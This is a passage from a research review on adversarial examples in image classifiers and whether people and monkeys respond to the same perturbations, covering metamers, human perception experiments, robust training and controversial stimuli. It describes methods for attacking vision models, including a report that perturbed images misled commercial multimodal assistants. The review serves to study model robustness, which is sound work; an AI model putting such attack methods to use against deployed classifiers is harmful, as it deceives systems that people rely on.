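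*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) used an earlier method that starts from a photograph instead of noise. It takes a random flat slice through a photograph from one category and searches the slice for images of another. In three-dimensional space, a random line generally misses another line but hits a plane. Likewise, a slice of dimension $d$ reliably meets a region only if their dimensions add up to at least about $D$, the dimension of the whole image space. Slices with far fewer than 100 dimensions were enough to reach every CIFAR-10 category, so each category must have more than 3,000 dimensions. This supports the claim that ordinary networks' categories are very high-dimensional.

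Fort and colleagues found that categories had more dimensions in networks trained on more data, and in networks that coped better with random noise and other common kinds of image damage. Networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which learn nothing general, had categories with fewer dimensions. The two studies measure dimension differently and examine different kinds of robustness, so both correlations may be right. But a network whose categories have few dimensions is evidently not always closer to human judgement.

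The human side of the comparison is weaker still, because the figure of 10 dimensions describes the photographs in a CIFAR-10 category. People also recognise cats in many images outside such collections, including drawings, tinted pictures and grainy ones. The model's set came from an unrestricted search, but nobody has done a similar search for the images that people would accept.

Suppose that the colour values in photographs of cats have a standard deviation of about 0.25. By a rough calculation, blending each photograph in equal parts with random static raises the participation ratio from 10 to about 54. If the photograph makes up only 30% of the blend, the ratio is about 560, more than twice that of the most robust networks. An experiment could test whether people still recognise the cats in these images. If they do, the gap could close for the most robust networks. It would probably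 remain for ordinary networks, because their samples are almost entirely static, and people do not see a cat in every image of static.

Researchers have started to map the human set directly. In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) altered a photograph along nine directions derived from a network's internal activity, and adjusted the size of each change according to people's answers. In each trial, a participant saw the original and an altered version for a fifth of a second each, then said which one a third image matched. People were less sensitive to changes based on the network's early layers than to those based on its later ones. However, these experiments find the point at which two images stop looking the same, and a picture of a cat is usually still recognizable as a cat well beyond that point. Nine directions are also very few compared with 3,072.

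### The same model, searched differently

The images that come out of a model depend on the search as well as on the model. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, obtained recognisable pictures from ordinary CLIP models, which have no training in producing images. Like an attacker, they followed the gradient to raise the similarity between an image and a caption. They changed only the way in which the search represents the image, writing it as a sum of components at many resolutions:

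$$I=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\tanh\Big(\sum_{r}\mathrm{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big)$$

$P_r$ is an image of $r$ by $r$ pixels, where $r$ runs from 1 to 224, and the program enlarges each one to full size before adding them up. Tanh keeps the pixel values within the permitted range. The search adjusts all the components at once. Changing the single pixel of $P_1$ alters the colour of the whole picture, and changing one pixel of $P_{10}$ alters a patch about 22 pixels wide. The search can therefore easily reach broad patterns that would require thousands of coordinated changes in an ordinary search. At each step the program also averages the gradient over 32 copies of the image with random shifts and added noise, so a pattern helps only if it still works after those changes.

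After 100 steps, captions such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland" gave pictures with a recognisable plume and landscape. Fort and Whitaker also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Adjusting the pixels directly gave the familiar noise. Combining the shifts, the added noise and three CLIP models produced some structure, but the picture became coherent only when they added the components at different resolutions. The full method worked with a single CLIP model.

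The noise that Salvatore and colleagues obtained from CLIP therefore shows only part of what CLIP has learned about a caption. Nothing in the resolution components describes a volcano, so the knowledge of what one looks like must come from CLIP. Even so, Fort and Whitaker describe the images that match a given caption as a mixture of meaningful pictures and noise-like patterns. CLIP gives both a high score, but a person would accept only the meaningful pictures.

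How much a better search helps seems to vary. When Feather and colleagues added a preference for smooth images to their search for AlexNet metamers, people recognised more of the metamers, but still far fewer than they did photographs. Feather and colleagues left such preferences out of their main experiments because they can hide differences between a model and a person. Their results are hard to compare with Fort and Whitaker's, who used a different model, had a different aim, and judged their pictures by eye instead of testing people. Fort and Whitaker's method also produced poor pictures with some CLIP models for no obvious reason, and there is no full theory of why it works.

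Fort and Whitaker had to penalise similarity to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" to stop their search from writing the caption's words into the image. A word written in an image can raise the score CLIP gives that image as a photograph of the thing the word names. So even among the images a person can recognise, CLIP's category includes some that the person would sort differently.

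## Experiments on whether people respond to the same changes

Some psychologists and machine-learning researchers have shown people images altered to mislead neural networks, to test whether people still see the original object. They use alterations designed for networks because they cannot compute a gradient through a person to find changes that would mislead people. If the altered images do not mislead people, people may be robust to such changes, or the experimenters may have been unable to find the ones that would work.

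### Brief glimpses

Elsayed and colleagues designed their experiment to make transfer to people likely. They attacked ten ImageNet networks at once, because an image that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. They gave each network a first layer that blurred the image roughly as the eye does, more strongly away from the centre. They limited the perturbation to 32/255 in L-infinity, which is large enough to notice on a screen. The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, then a rapid series of high-contrast patterns that interrupted further processing. They pressed one of two buttons to say whether they had seen, for example, a cat or a dog.

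People might make more mistakes on such images just because the perturbation spoils the picture. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. This keeps the amount and kind of noise the same but breaks its alignment with the image. The flipped perturbations changed the answers of two further networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the upright ones misled those networks between 57% and 89% of the time. People also made more mistakes with the upright perturbations. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, give a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 9 percentage points for the difference. (Their first experiment has the same design and the same number of participants in every group, so it appears to be the same data and not a replication.)

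In another condition, neither answer was correct. A participant might see an image of an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". People chose the targeted animal more than half the time, although the bias was reliable only when they answered quickly. This bias is better evidence that the perturbation carries information about the target category, since damage to the picture would not favour one wrong answer over the other.

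Elsayed and colleagues say that people with no time limit generally still saw the original object, so the participants had made a mistake and the image had not become a picture of something else. But when Veerabadran and colleagues later gave people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs at the same perturbation budget, the error rate was 13.5% with the upright perturbations and 8.9% with the flipped ones. They accept that the perturbations may have hidden details that distinguish the two animals, which could also explain part of the original effect.

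Other work found no effect on people's answers. Han, Yoon and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks*, scanned the brains of 14 people as they looked at altered pictures for 300 milliseconds each. Brain activity differed slightly between adversarial and random noise, but neither made people worse at judging whether two successive pictures belonged to the same category. But the only categories were animate and inanimate, and every attack was designed to make a network label the picture "gibbon". Half of the pictures showed human or animal faces, which are animate just as a gibbon is, so even a completely successful attack on those pictures would not have changed the right answer.

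### Guessing the machine's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) let people look at pictures for as long as they liked, told them that a machine had labelled the pictures, and asked them to guess its labels. Many of the pictures were the patterned fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved, such as the "baseball" with red stitching. Others were coloured static, distorted digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer-generated objects with misleading textures. In most of the eight experiments, close to 90% of participants agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. Participants did about as well when Zhou and Firestone didn't mention a machine and just asked "What is this?".

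Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed these data and objected to how Zhou and Firestone counted agreement. With 48 images and 48 labels, a participant who guesses at random matches the machine on one image on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the machine, along with half of those with exactly one. By that measure, 45% of participants guessing at random would agree with the machine. The table compares the share of participants above chance with the average share of images on which people and the machine agreed.

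| Images and task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned images, machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Patterned images, machine's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Patterned images, 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Patterned images, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10% | 2% |
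| Coloured static, eight images to match with a label | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Distorted digits, nine possible answers | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch, two labels | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Objects with misleading textures, two labels | 83% | 60% | 50% |

None of the 335 participants in the two 48-label experiments agreed with the machine on as many as half of the images. A few images plainly showed the object the machine had named, such as a chain-link fence, but agreement was at or below chance for 21 of the 48.

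Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments to find out where the remaining agreement came from. One of the fooling images contains a glowing orange curve, which a network labels "volcano" with more than 99% confidence. "Volcano" is an easy guess among random labels, but people had little basis for choosing it over "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which also fit an orange glow. Over ten such images, people's agreement with the network fell from 49.8% with random labels to 28.5% with competing ones, where chance was 25%. The experimenters made the test hard on purpose, picking competing labels that looked tempting to them. But the network also had those labels among its 1,000 options and still gave its own label nearly full confidence.

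The choice of image mattered as much. Nguyen and colleagues had evolved several images for each category, all of which the network labelled with equal confidence. People's agreement with the network was well above chance when Dujmović and colleagues used the image that people found most like its category, but below chance when they used the least similar one. If the network's concept of a penguin matched the human one, replacing one "penguin" image with another should have made little difference. Dujmović and colleagues also generated images of static that fooled AlexNet and another network, and asked people which of three such images matched a category. People's choices were at chance, and no single image did reliably better.

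Some adversarial examples exploit a quirk of one network, which might be the only reason people don't label them as that network does. Dujmović and colleagues therefore collected 20 images on which at least nine of ten networks agreed. When people chose between the networks' label and competing labels, they still picked the networks' label less often than chance. Two networks picked at random gave the same label more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person did so only about 10% of the time. People agreed with one another more often than they agreed with the networks, so their answers were not purely random.

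Both teams found some agreement above chance, and their data are compatible. People can often find a feature in the image that fits the machine's label, but the feature usually fits many other labels equally well. Zhou and Firestone themselves distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing. A cloud, for example, can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is one. Neither a classifier without a "none of these" option nor a participant who has to pick a label can express this difference. Forced choices therefore show which features people notice, but not the most obvious disagreement, which is that a person would not call the picture a bagel at all.

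### Small changes and unlimited time

Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could find the gibbon in the famous altered panda image, even when shown the right label. Veerabadran and colleagues looked for traces of such an effect, using smaller perturbation budgets than earlier experiments on people. Their three experiments with unlimited viewing time used budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255, and each had between 389 and 396 participants. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side and picked the one that looked more like a given category. Both versions plainly showed the same object, so participants could not use the object's identity to choose between them.

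In the first of these experiments (Experiment 2 in the paper), both pictures might show a cat, one altered to raise the networks' confidence in "cat" and the other to lower it. People tended to pick the one altered to raise it as more cat-like. But a perturbation could make a cat more cat-like just by sharpening the picture, so Experiment 3 used photographs of something else. One version had a perturbation towards "cat", and the other had the same perturbation flipped from left to right. Flipping controls for the amount of noise, but not for how visible the noise is on the photograph. In Experiment 4, the two versions had perturbations towards different categories, such as "sheep" and "chair", and the question alternated between the two categories. Participants chose differently depending on the question, so they could not have been picking the clearer or the more distorted picture every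 time.

In all three experiments, people's choices leaned the same way as the networks', by about 3 to 7 percentage points above the 50% expected by chance. This bias grew with the budget and was detectable even at a budget of 2.

This effect is very small compared with the effect of the same images on networks. In Experiment 4, at a budget of 2, people chose the version favoured by the perturbation in 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network that Veerabadran and colleagues had not used to make the images. If the perturbation determined some answers and the rest were random guesses between the two versions, it determined about 4% of people's answers and 71% of the network's. The perturbations also did not change what people thought the picture showed. When asked to classify a single image, participants made few errors even at a budget of 16.

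The bias is small, but it is relevant to the experiments with mislabelled photographs, where Ilyas and colleagues inferred that people cannot see the patterns. People may respond weakly to some patterns of that kind, in which case people and networks differ partly in how much weight they give those patterns.

Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the shared response to what they call higher-order statistics, meaning regularities in photographs that involve many pixels at once. They argue by elimination. They made perturbations with two kinds of network. One was convolutional, so it applied the same small filters across the whole image, somewhat as early visual areas in the brain do. The other used self-attention, which compares distant patches of the image directly and has no such resemblance to the visual system. Perturbations from either network biased people, by 1.5 and 2.5 percentage points,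 so the networks' anatomical likeness to the brain cannot be the main cause. Photographs are the most obvious thing the networks and people have in common. But both networks learned from the same data, so the experiment supports this explanation only indirectly.

When a picture has the outline of a cat but the skin of an elephant, people call it a cat, while many ImageNet networks classify it as an elephant. This reliance on texture depends on training, since networks trained on images with scrambled textures come to rely on shape. More recently, *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reported a similar shift after training on ordinary images altered to mimic how human eyesight matures. On a standard set of images with altered textures, Veerabadran and colleagues' self-attention network had a shape bias of 46.9%, compared with 41.7% for their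 convolutional network. The self-attention network's perturbations also followed the edges of objects more closely, and when people compared perturbations from the two networks directly, they chose its images as the better example of the target category 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance. A preference for shape may therefore bring a network's cues closer to people's, but two networks are too few to establish this, and networks trained to rely on shape still produce metamers that people cannot recognise.

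### Perturbations from robust networks

Perturbations affect people much more when experimenters make them by attacking adversarially trained networks. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) compared perturbations from an ordinary ResNet-50 with perturbations from adversarially trained versions of it. The experimenters limited the total length of the change, using limits up to an L2 distance of 30 in most tests. Their images have 150,528 values on a scale from 0 to 1, so a length of 30 corresponds to an average change of about 20/255 per value. Random noise of that length does not stop people from recognising objects, and two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine animal categories.

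Perturbations of length 30 from the ordinary network had almost no effect on people. Those from a network trained with an L2 budget of 3 made people miss the original category about 90% of the time. When the attack aimed at a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. The 90% and 60% figures are corrected for inattentive answers. As a comparison, the researchers blended the photograph with a real picture from the target category, changing it by up to the same length, and this had no effect.

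The effect was about the same for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds. It also appeared with photographs collected from social media, where people chose the target 55% of the time, and with images of random noise, where they chose it 70% of the time.

The size of the change cannot explain why these perturbations worked so much better than earlier ones. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) calculated in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* that the perturbations Elsayed and colleagues used had a length of about 49, yet those perturbations raised people's error rate by only a few percentage points. Robust training seems to have led the network to depend on changes that people also notice. The effects on people also varied with the training budget, and were much weaker with a budget of 1 and somewhat weaker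 with a budget of 10.

Gaziv and colleagues also compared people with a second robust network, which had the same design and training but different random starting weights. This comparison is fairer because the attack has to transfer from the first network in both cases. Disrupting people as often as the second network took a change about twice as large. The gap was far larger for ordinary networks, whose perturbations transferred to one another but hardly at all to people.

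It is debatable whether these images are adversarial examples. If an altered photograph of a dog looks like a frog to most people, "frog" is arguably the right answer, and a network that gives it has made no mistake. Elsayed and colleagues could reply that people who looked longer could still see the original object, but this reply is not open to Gaziv and colleagues, because longer viewing made little difference in their experiments. Two of them had also been on Guo's team, which warned that an L2 budget above 20 allows someone to paste a new object into the picture without using a model. The comparison with blended photographs does not fully answer this concern, because blending spreads a faint picture over the whole image, whereas pasting concentrates the change in one place. However, the perturbations began to work well below that limit, and people were already choosing the target category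 more than 10% of the time at an L2 norm of about 9.

A similar doubt can arise at the perturbation budgets researchers normally use. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attacks, limited to 8/255, on a model that combines several resolutions of an image. The successful attacks quite often also changed what a person saw. This was an informal observation, not an experiment on people, but it means that some of the errors counted against a robust model may not be errors.

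The altered images show that the human boundary between two categories can pass much closer to an ordinary photograph than most researchers had assumed. Gaziv and colleagues call the nearby crossing points "wormholes". People tolerate a random change of length 30 but not a well-chosen one. Szegedy and colleagues first found the same pattern in networks, with far smaller changes. A robust network can locate some of these crossing points, but this doesn't show that the network's whole boundary matches the human one. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* that a partial match is enough for such images to transfer.

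### Recordings from monkeys

Experiments on monkeys come closer to attacking a brain directly. Guo and colleagues recorded from small groups of cells at 21 sites in a macaque's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that recognises objects in primates. They gave an adversarially trained network an output for each site, initially with random weights. They then attacked the network, showed the monkey the original and altered images, trained the network to predict the recorded responses, and repeated this cycle over six days. To compare cells with the units of artificial networks, they divided each response to a perturbation by the normal variation in that cell's or unit's responses to unaltered photographs.

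The monkey's cells were about ten times less sensitive than units near the output of an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than the corresponding units of two adversarially trained networks. Some of the perturbations that changed the cells' responses were tiny. A change of length 1 is smaller than turning a single black pixel white. In a separate test, people asked whether an image had been altered by that much were right 51% of the time, when guessing would make them right 50% of the time.

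With larger changes, Guo and colleagues could make a site respond strongly to images from categories that normally produced weak responses. One site responded weakly to dogs, but a perturbation of length 2.5 made its response to photographs of dogs as strong as its response to its preferred category. The average length needed across 17 sites was 4. At a length of 10, altered images from the least preferred categories produced an average of 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for unaltered images from the most preferred ones. However, the altered images did not usually look like members of the preferred category.

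Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) later achieved finer control in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*. They tried to raise the activity of chosen sites in three monkeys' brains while leaving neighbouring sites alone. They recorded responses on one day, used a network to help design nearly imperceptible perturbations overnight, and tested them the next day. One site normally produced between 54 and 294 spikes per second in response to photographs, and the altered versions raised its average to 514. Untargeted sites changed little. The network correctly predicted which patterns of activity would be easiest to induce but overestimated how strong the effects would be, so it only partly matched the monkeys' brains.

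These recordings measure cell activity, not what the monkey thinks a picture shows. Guo and colleagues find it paradoxical that the cells are sensitive while perception seems stable. Perception may be less stable than it seems, because nobody has attacked it as thoroughly. Or the brain may correct for the disturbance, either by combining many cells or at a later stage. People and networks could then respond to some of the same patterns and still classify a picture differently.

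### Performance and competence

Even a clear difference in behaviour may have a superficial cause. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) borrows a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology between what a creature knows and what it does. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface. They know something about gravity but lack the hand control to show it. Firestone argues that comparisons between people and machines should likewise allow for each side's limitations.

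He suggests three ways to do this. Experimenters can give the machine human limitations, as Elsayed and colleagues did with their model of the eye, or give people the machine's limitations, such as a fixed list of labels. They can also adapt the task separately for people and machines. In one case he discusses, people could recognise an object from a small piece of a photograph until the piece shrank below a certain size, when they suddenly failed, while networks got worse gradually. The researchers had chosen those pieces by testing people. When other researchers chose pieces by testing networks, the networks also failed suddenly.

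Allowing for the limits of screens and eyes matters most when perturbations are imperceptible. Some are too small for an ordinary screen to display, and the eye loses further detail. If a perturbation never reaches the part of the brain that recognises objects, we can't learn anything about how that part works from a person's lack of response.

The limits of human eyesight cannot explain all of these differences. Dujmović and colleagues point out that the same method produced some fooling images that people could match to a label and others that they could not, and nothing suggests that only the second kind relied on details too fine to see. Other attacks change an object's colours or its pose, which people see but ignore. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) similarly tested geometric patterns laid over photographs. At the strongest setting, even the best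 networks misclassified about 13% of the images that people identified correctly. Guo's recordings also suggest that some changes too faint for people to report still reach the brain, at least in a monkey.

Firestone's distinction matters for the claim that a network and a person rely on different cues, because a person with sharper eyes might use the same cues as the network. It does not matter for the claim that the two would sort the same digital images differently. The pattern does not change how the person categorizes the image, whether the cause is the retina or something deeper.

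Researchers cannot compute a gradient for a person or a monkey as they can for a network, and no choice of screen or label list can remove this imbalance. If people have weaknesses of their own, like those Nakkiran found in networks, attacks that transfer from networks would miss them. All the effects measured on people and monkeys are therefore minimum estimates. In Guo's experiment, the response to the smallest perturbations grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth, only because the model of the monkey's cells had improved. Guo and colleagues propose a similar cycle for human perception, with people's answers in place of the recordings.

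## Whether training for robustness makes categories more human

If small perturbations change a network's output because the network relies on patterns that people ignore, then training it to resist them might bring its categories closer to people's. The metamers of robust networks and the experiments by Gaziv and colleagues suggest that it does, but a partial match could explain both, so researchers have also compared the categories directly.

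### Gradients that people can recognise

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) reason that adversarial training makes a network insensitive to changes that people also ignore.

Tsipras and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel and displayed it as a picture. The picture looked like noise for ordinary networks, but for adversarially trained networks it followed the edges and other visible features of the object, even though they had only rescaled and clipped the values. They then ran attacks far beyond the training budget, such as an L2 budget of 40 on restricted ImageNet, where they had trained with a budget of 1. When they attacked an ordinary network, the altered photograph looked like a noisy version of the original, but when they attacked a robust one, it often looked like a member of another category.

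Their explanation of why robust networks lose clean accuracy also bears on human categories. Imagine an input with one measurement that matches the label with probability $p$ = 95%, and many others that are each only faintly related to it. A classifier that averages the faint measurements can be more than 99% accurate, but an attacker who shifts each of them slightly can reverse the average. Tsipras and colleagues prove that against such an attacker, a classifier with an error rate of $\delta$ on ordinary inputs has a robust accuracy of at most

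$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

At 99% clean accuracy, that is 19%. A classifier that uses only the first measurement has 95% accuracy, both clean and robust. If photographs resemble this example, some of the accuracy a network loses in adversarial training came from patterns people do not use, and losing it would make the network more human. *VanillaBench* reports an average loss of 7.6 percentage points for CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

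Tsipras and colleagues called their work on gradients "only exploratory" and judged the pictures by eye. Two years later, the review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) noted that claims about the human alignment of robust networks were still based mostly on visualisations. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) replaced visual judgement with a measurement, comparing each network's gradient with an independent estimate of the direction in which an image becomes more typical of the data. On CIFAR-10, the similarity rose with robustness up to an intermediate level and then fell.

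### Where robust accuracy stands

On RobustBench, the network that Mądry's group trained in 2017 has a robust accuracy of 44.04% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The best network on the list reaches 73.71%, with a clean accuracy of 93.68%. Another entry scored 75.28% on the standard test, but a stronger attack lowered that to 73.10%. The upper end of the 27% to 64% range in one of *VanillaBench*'s captions is therefore too low. On CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs in 100 categories, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench is 42.66%.

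The CIFAR-10 record dates from 2024, and the survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) still listed it as the state of the art in October 2026. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) nevertheless reports consistent gains in both clean and robust accuracy from using image generators' internal representations during training.

Commercial models that accept both images and text still misread perturbed images. In October 2026, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy showed an altered picture of a panda to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and all three described a dog. When they altered a picture of a dog, the models described cutting tools such as heavy shears.

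### When the attack changes the picture

The network that holds the CIFAR-10 record comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They wanted to know whether larger networks and more data would eventually solve the problem. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million computer-generated images, and fitted a formula to the results. For generated images as good as real ones, it reduces to

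$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

where $L$ is a loss that combines performance on clean and attacked images, $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of images. The other letters are constants that they estimated from the training runs. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ remains however large they get. Bartoldson and colleagues converted the predicted losses into accuracies and found that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Getting there would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, which they put at roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. Their record network took a little over $10^{21}$.

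To find out why robust accuracy might level off below 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images that this network misclassified under attack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence, and 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had produced a recognisable object of another category. The rest showed no clear object.

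These invalid images support the idea that robust training makes categories more human. An attack at the usual budget of 8/255 sometimes has to change what people see in the image in order to change this network's answer. The benchmark then counts the new answer as an error, even though people would give the same one.

However, 1,902 of the 2,629 images were valid, so 72% of the network's errors were on pictures that could still be identified. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%, so the gap between them stays at about 17 percentage points.

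The estimate for people is rough because it assumes that they would correctly label all 7,371 attacked images that the network got right, and because nobody had designed an attack against people. The three people also misread more than a tenth of the unaltered versions of the 2,629 images, so the attack cannot have caused all their mistakes. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that the human figure of 90.46% is close to the level at which their formula predicts robust accuracy will stop rising. That could be partly coincidence, since the human figure depends on images built to fool one network, and attacks on a more robust network might more often change what people see.

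### A defence that seemed closer to human vision

Bartoldson's projection assumes today's methods, so it might not apply to a network that processed images more as people do. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed such a network. Human eyes make constant small movements and see the same object at many levels of detail, so they gave their network four versions of every image at once, at different resolutions and with random shifts and noise. They also found that when an attack makes a network's final layer label a dog as a car, the activity in earlier layers still mostly indicates a dog. Their defence therefore combined predictions from several layers, with a rule that stops any single layer from dominating.

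Without adversarial training, they reported robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10, close to the best published results, and about 48% on CIFAR-100, above the best published results. When they changed a blank image to raise its score for a category, recognisable features of that category appeared. They proposed the "Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis", that a model will be robust if attacks on it typically look meaningful to people.

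Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its published code and got similar results on the standard test, 61.8% and 47.9%. An attack adapted to the defence lowered these figures to about 11% and 14%. The random changes to the image and the rule for combining layers had hidden the gradient, so the standard test had missed adversarial examples. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this by altering the network so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The original test found one only 60% of the time.

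The first version of the re-evaluation had a bug that allowed perturbations up to ten times larger than the rules permit. Fort found the bug, and the lower figures above come from the corrected version.

Some of the perturbations looked meaningful even though the network was not very robust. A recognisable picture shows that one way of raising the network's score produces an image that makes sense to people, but an attacker can still succeed by finding another way that does not. Fort and Whitaker's pictures from ordinary CLIP models also suggest that recognisable pictures can come from models that are not robust.

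Natural-looking gradients may still help make a classifier robust without guaranteeing it. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained classifiers directly to have gradients that match human perception, and the classifiers became more robust. But neither natural-looking gradients nor robustness measures how often a network and a person would put the same image in the same category.

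### Controversial stimuli

A direct comparison needs images that the models classify differently, so that people's answers can distinguish between them. Ordinary photographs seldom work because accurate models mostly agree about them, even if they reach their answers differently. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, give the example of pets, which their owners photograph with phones, and wild animals, which professionals photograph with better cameras. A model could sort the animals by learning to tell the cameras apart and still score well.

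Golan and colleagues therefore used an optimiser to create images about which two models confidently disagree. They call these images controversial stimuli. In its simplest form, the score that the optimiser raises is

$$c(x)=\min\{\,p_A(y_a\mid x),\;p_B(y_b\mid x)\,\}$$

where $p_A(y_a\mid x)$ is the probability that model A assigns to one category, say "cat", and $p_B(y_b\mid x)$ is the probability that model B assigns to another, say "horse". Because the score is the smaller of the two, it is high only when both models are confident. Golan and colleagues then ask people what the image shows. At least one model must disagree with them, so the researchers do not have to assume that an altered image keeps its original label. The search also needs no perturbation budget, and theirs usually began with random noise.

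They tested nine digit classifiers with 30 people, and seven CIFAR-10 classifiers with 60. Participants rated how likely each category was to be present and could give a high rating to several categories or to none, which avoids the problem with forced choices.

When both models were ordinary classifiers, people usually saw nothing meaningful in the images. One digit classifier still detected digits in images that had none, even though it had trained on many such images. When one of the CIFAR-10 models was adversarially trained, people could more often make out the category it had assigned. Across all the CIFAR-10 images, the two adversarially trained classifiers predicted people's ratings better than the ordinary classifiers did. This is some of the best evidence that robust training brings categories closer to human ones.

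Adversarial training did not make the models' categories fully human. Golan and colleagues measured how well the average ratings of the other participants predicted each participant's ratings, and every model predicted them less well. A model that learned what images typically look like, as well as how to classify them, did better overall than the adversarially trained models.

### Robust classifiers against each other

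In November 2026, Reznik and colleagues applied the method to larger photographs and stronger models. They chose four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers with robust accuracies between 42.2% and 62.3% at 4/255. Two were convolutional (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two were transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L).

In the earlier experiments, searches that set one robust model against another had often produced unrecognisable images. A confident answer to such an image is a mistake, but it says little about where a model draws the line between lions and frogs. Reznik and colleagues therefore searched only among the outputs of BigGAN, a network that generates pictures resembling ImageNet photographs. Their optimiser adjusted the 128 numbers that determine the details of a picture, as well as the mixture of two categories that BigGAN was to draw. It minimised

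$$-\log f_\theta(A\mid x)-\log f_\phi(B\mid x)$$

where $f_\theta(A\mid x)$ is the probability that one classifier assigns to category $A$, and $f_\phi(B\mid x)$ is the probability that the other assigns to category $B$. The optimiser tried a batch of candidates, moved towards the best ones and repeated, so it needed only the classifiers' outputs and could not fail because of a hidden gradient.

The experiment used eight categories, including golden retriever, lion, race car and container ship. The four classifiers form six pairs, and there are 56 ways to assign two different categories to the members of a pair. Three images per combination made 1,008 images, all of which contained object-like forms. Sixty people judged 168 images each, with ten people judging each image. They chose between the two classifiers' labels with no time limit and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

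Each classifier agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the images made to target it, which is no better than chance. The majority answer of the other nine participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers did no better on images that people found easy. They agreed with people 45.3% to 54.5% of the time when all ten participants gave the same answer, and 48.0% to 52.6% of the time when a participant was certain. On a measure that also accounted for confidence, the two convolutional classifiers matched people weakly, and the transformers showed no reliable match.

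Reznik and colleagues then tested another 17 robust classifiers from RobustBench, none of which they had used to make the images. The classifiers agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average (range 60.7% to 73.2%), while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The 81.3% is lower than the figures around 86% because one other person is a less reliable guide than the majority of nine. The classifiers agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, so they do not seem to share a single non-human way of sorting these images.

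### Targeted and untargeted images

Reznik and colleagues used a simulation to show that agreement near 50% was not inevitable for any one classifier, even though the images were built so that two classifiers would disagree on them. They took each classifier in turn and generated artificial participants whose preferences followed its outputs, with enough randomness to reproduce the real participants' disagreements. That classifier then scored between 85.5% and 87.9% on the images targeting it. If the boundaries of any of the four classifiers had matched people's, that classifier would have scored about as high with the real participants.

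Each participant's answer matches exactly one of the two classifiers behind the image, so the four classifiers' scores must average about 50%. If one had scored 86%, the other three would have averaged about 38%. The actual scores show that none of the four is much closer to people than the others, but they do not show how far all four are from people. Four classifiers that matched people on nearly every image could also score 50%, as long as the optimiser kept finding the rare cases in which one of them was wrong.

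Such cases were not hard to find. Eight searches per combination were enough to produce 991 of the 1,008 images, and all of them came from a generator of fairly natural pictures. The targeted result therefore shows that a search can find object-like images on which a robust classifier and people clearly disagree, which is what matters when something optimises against the classifier.
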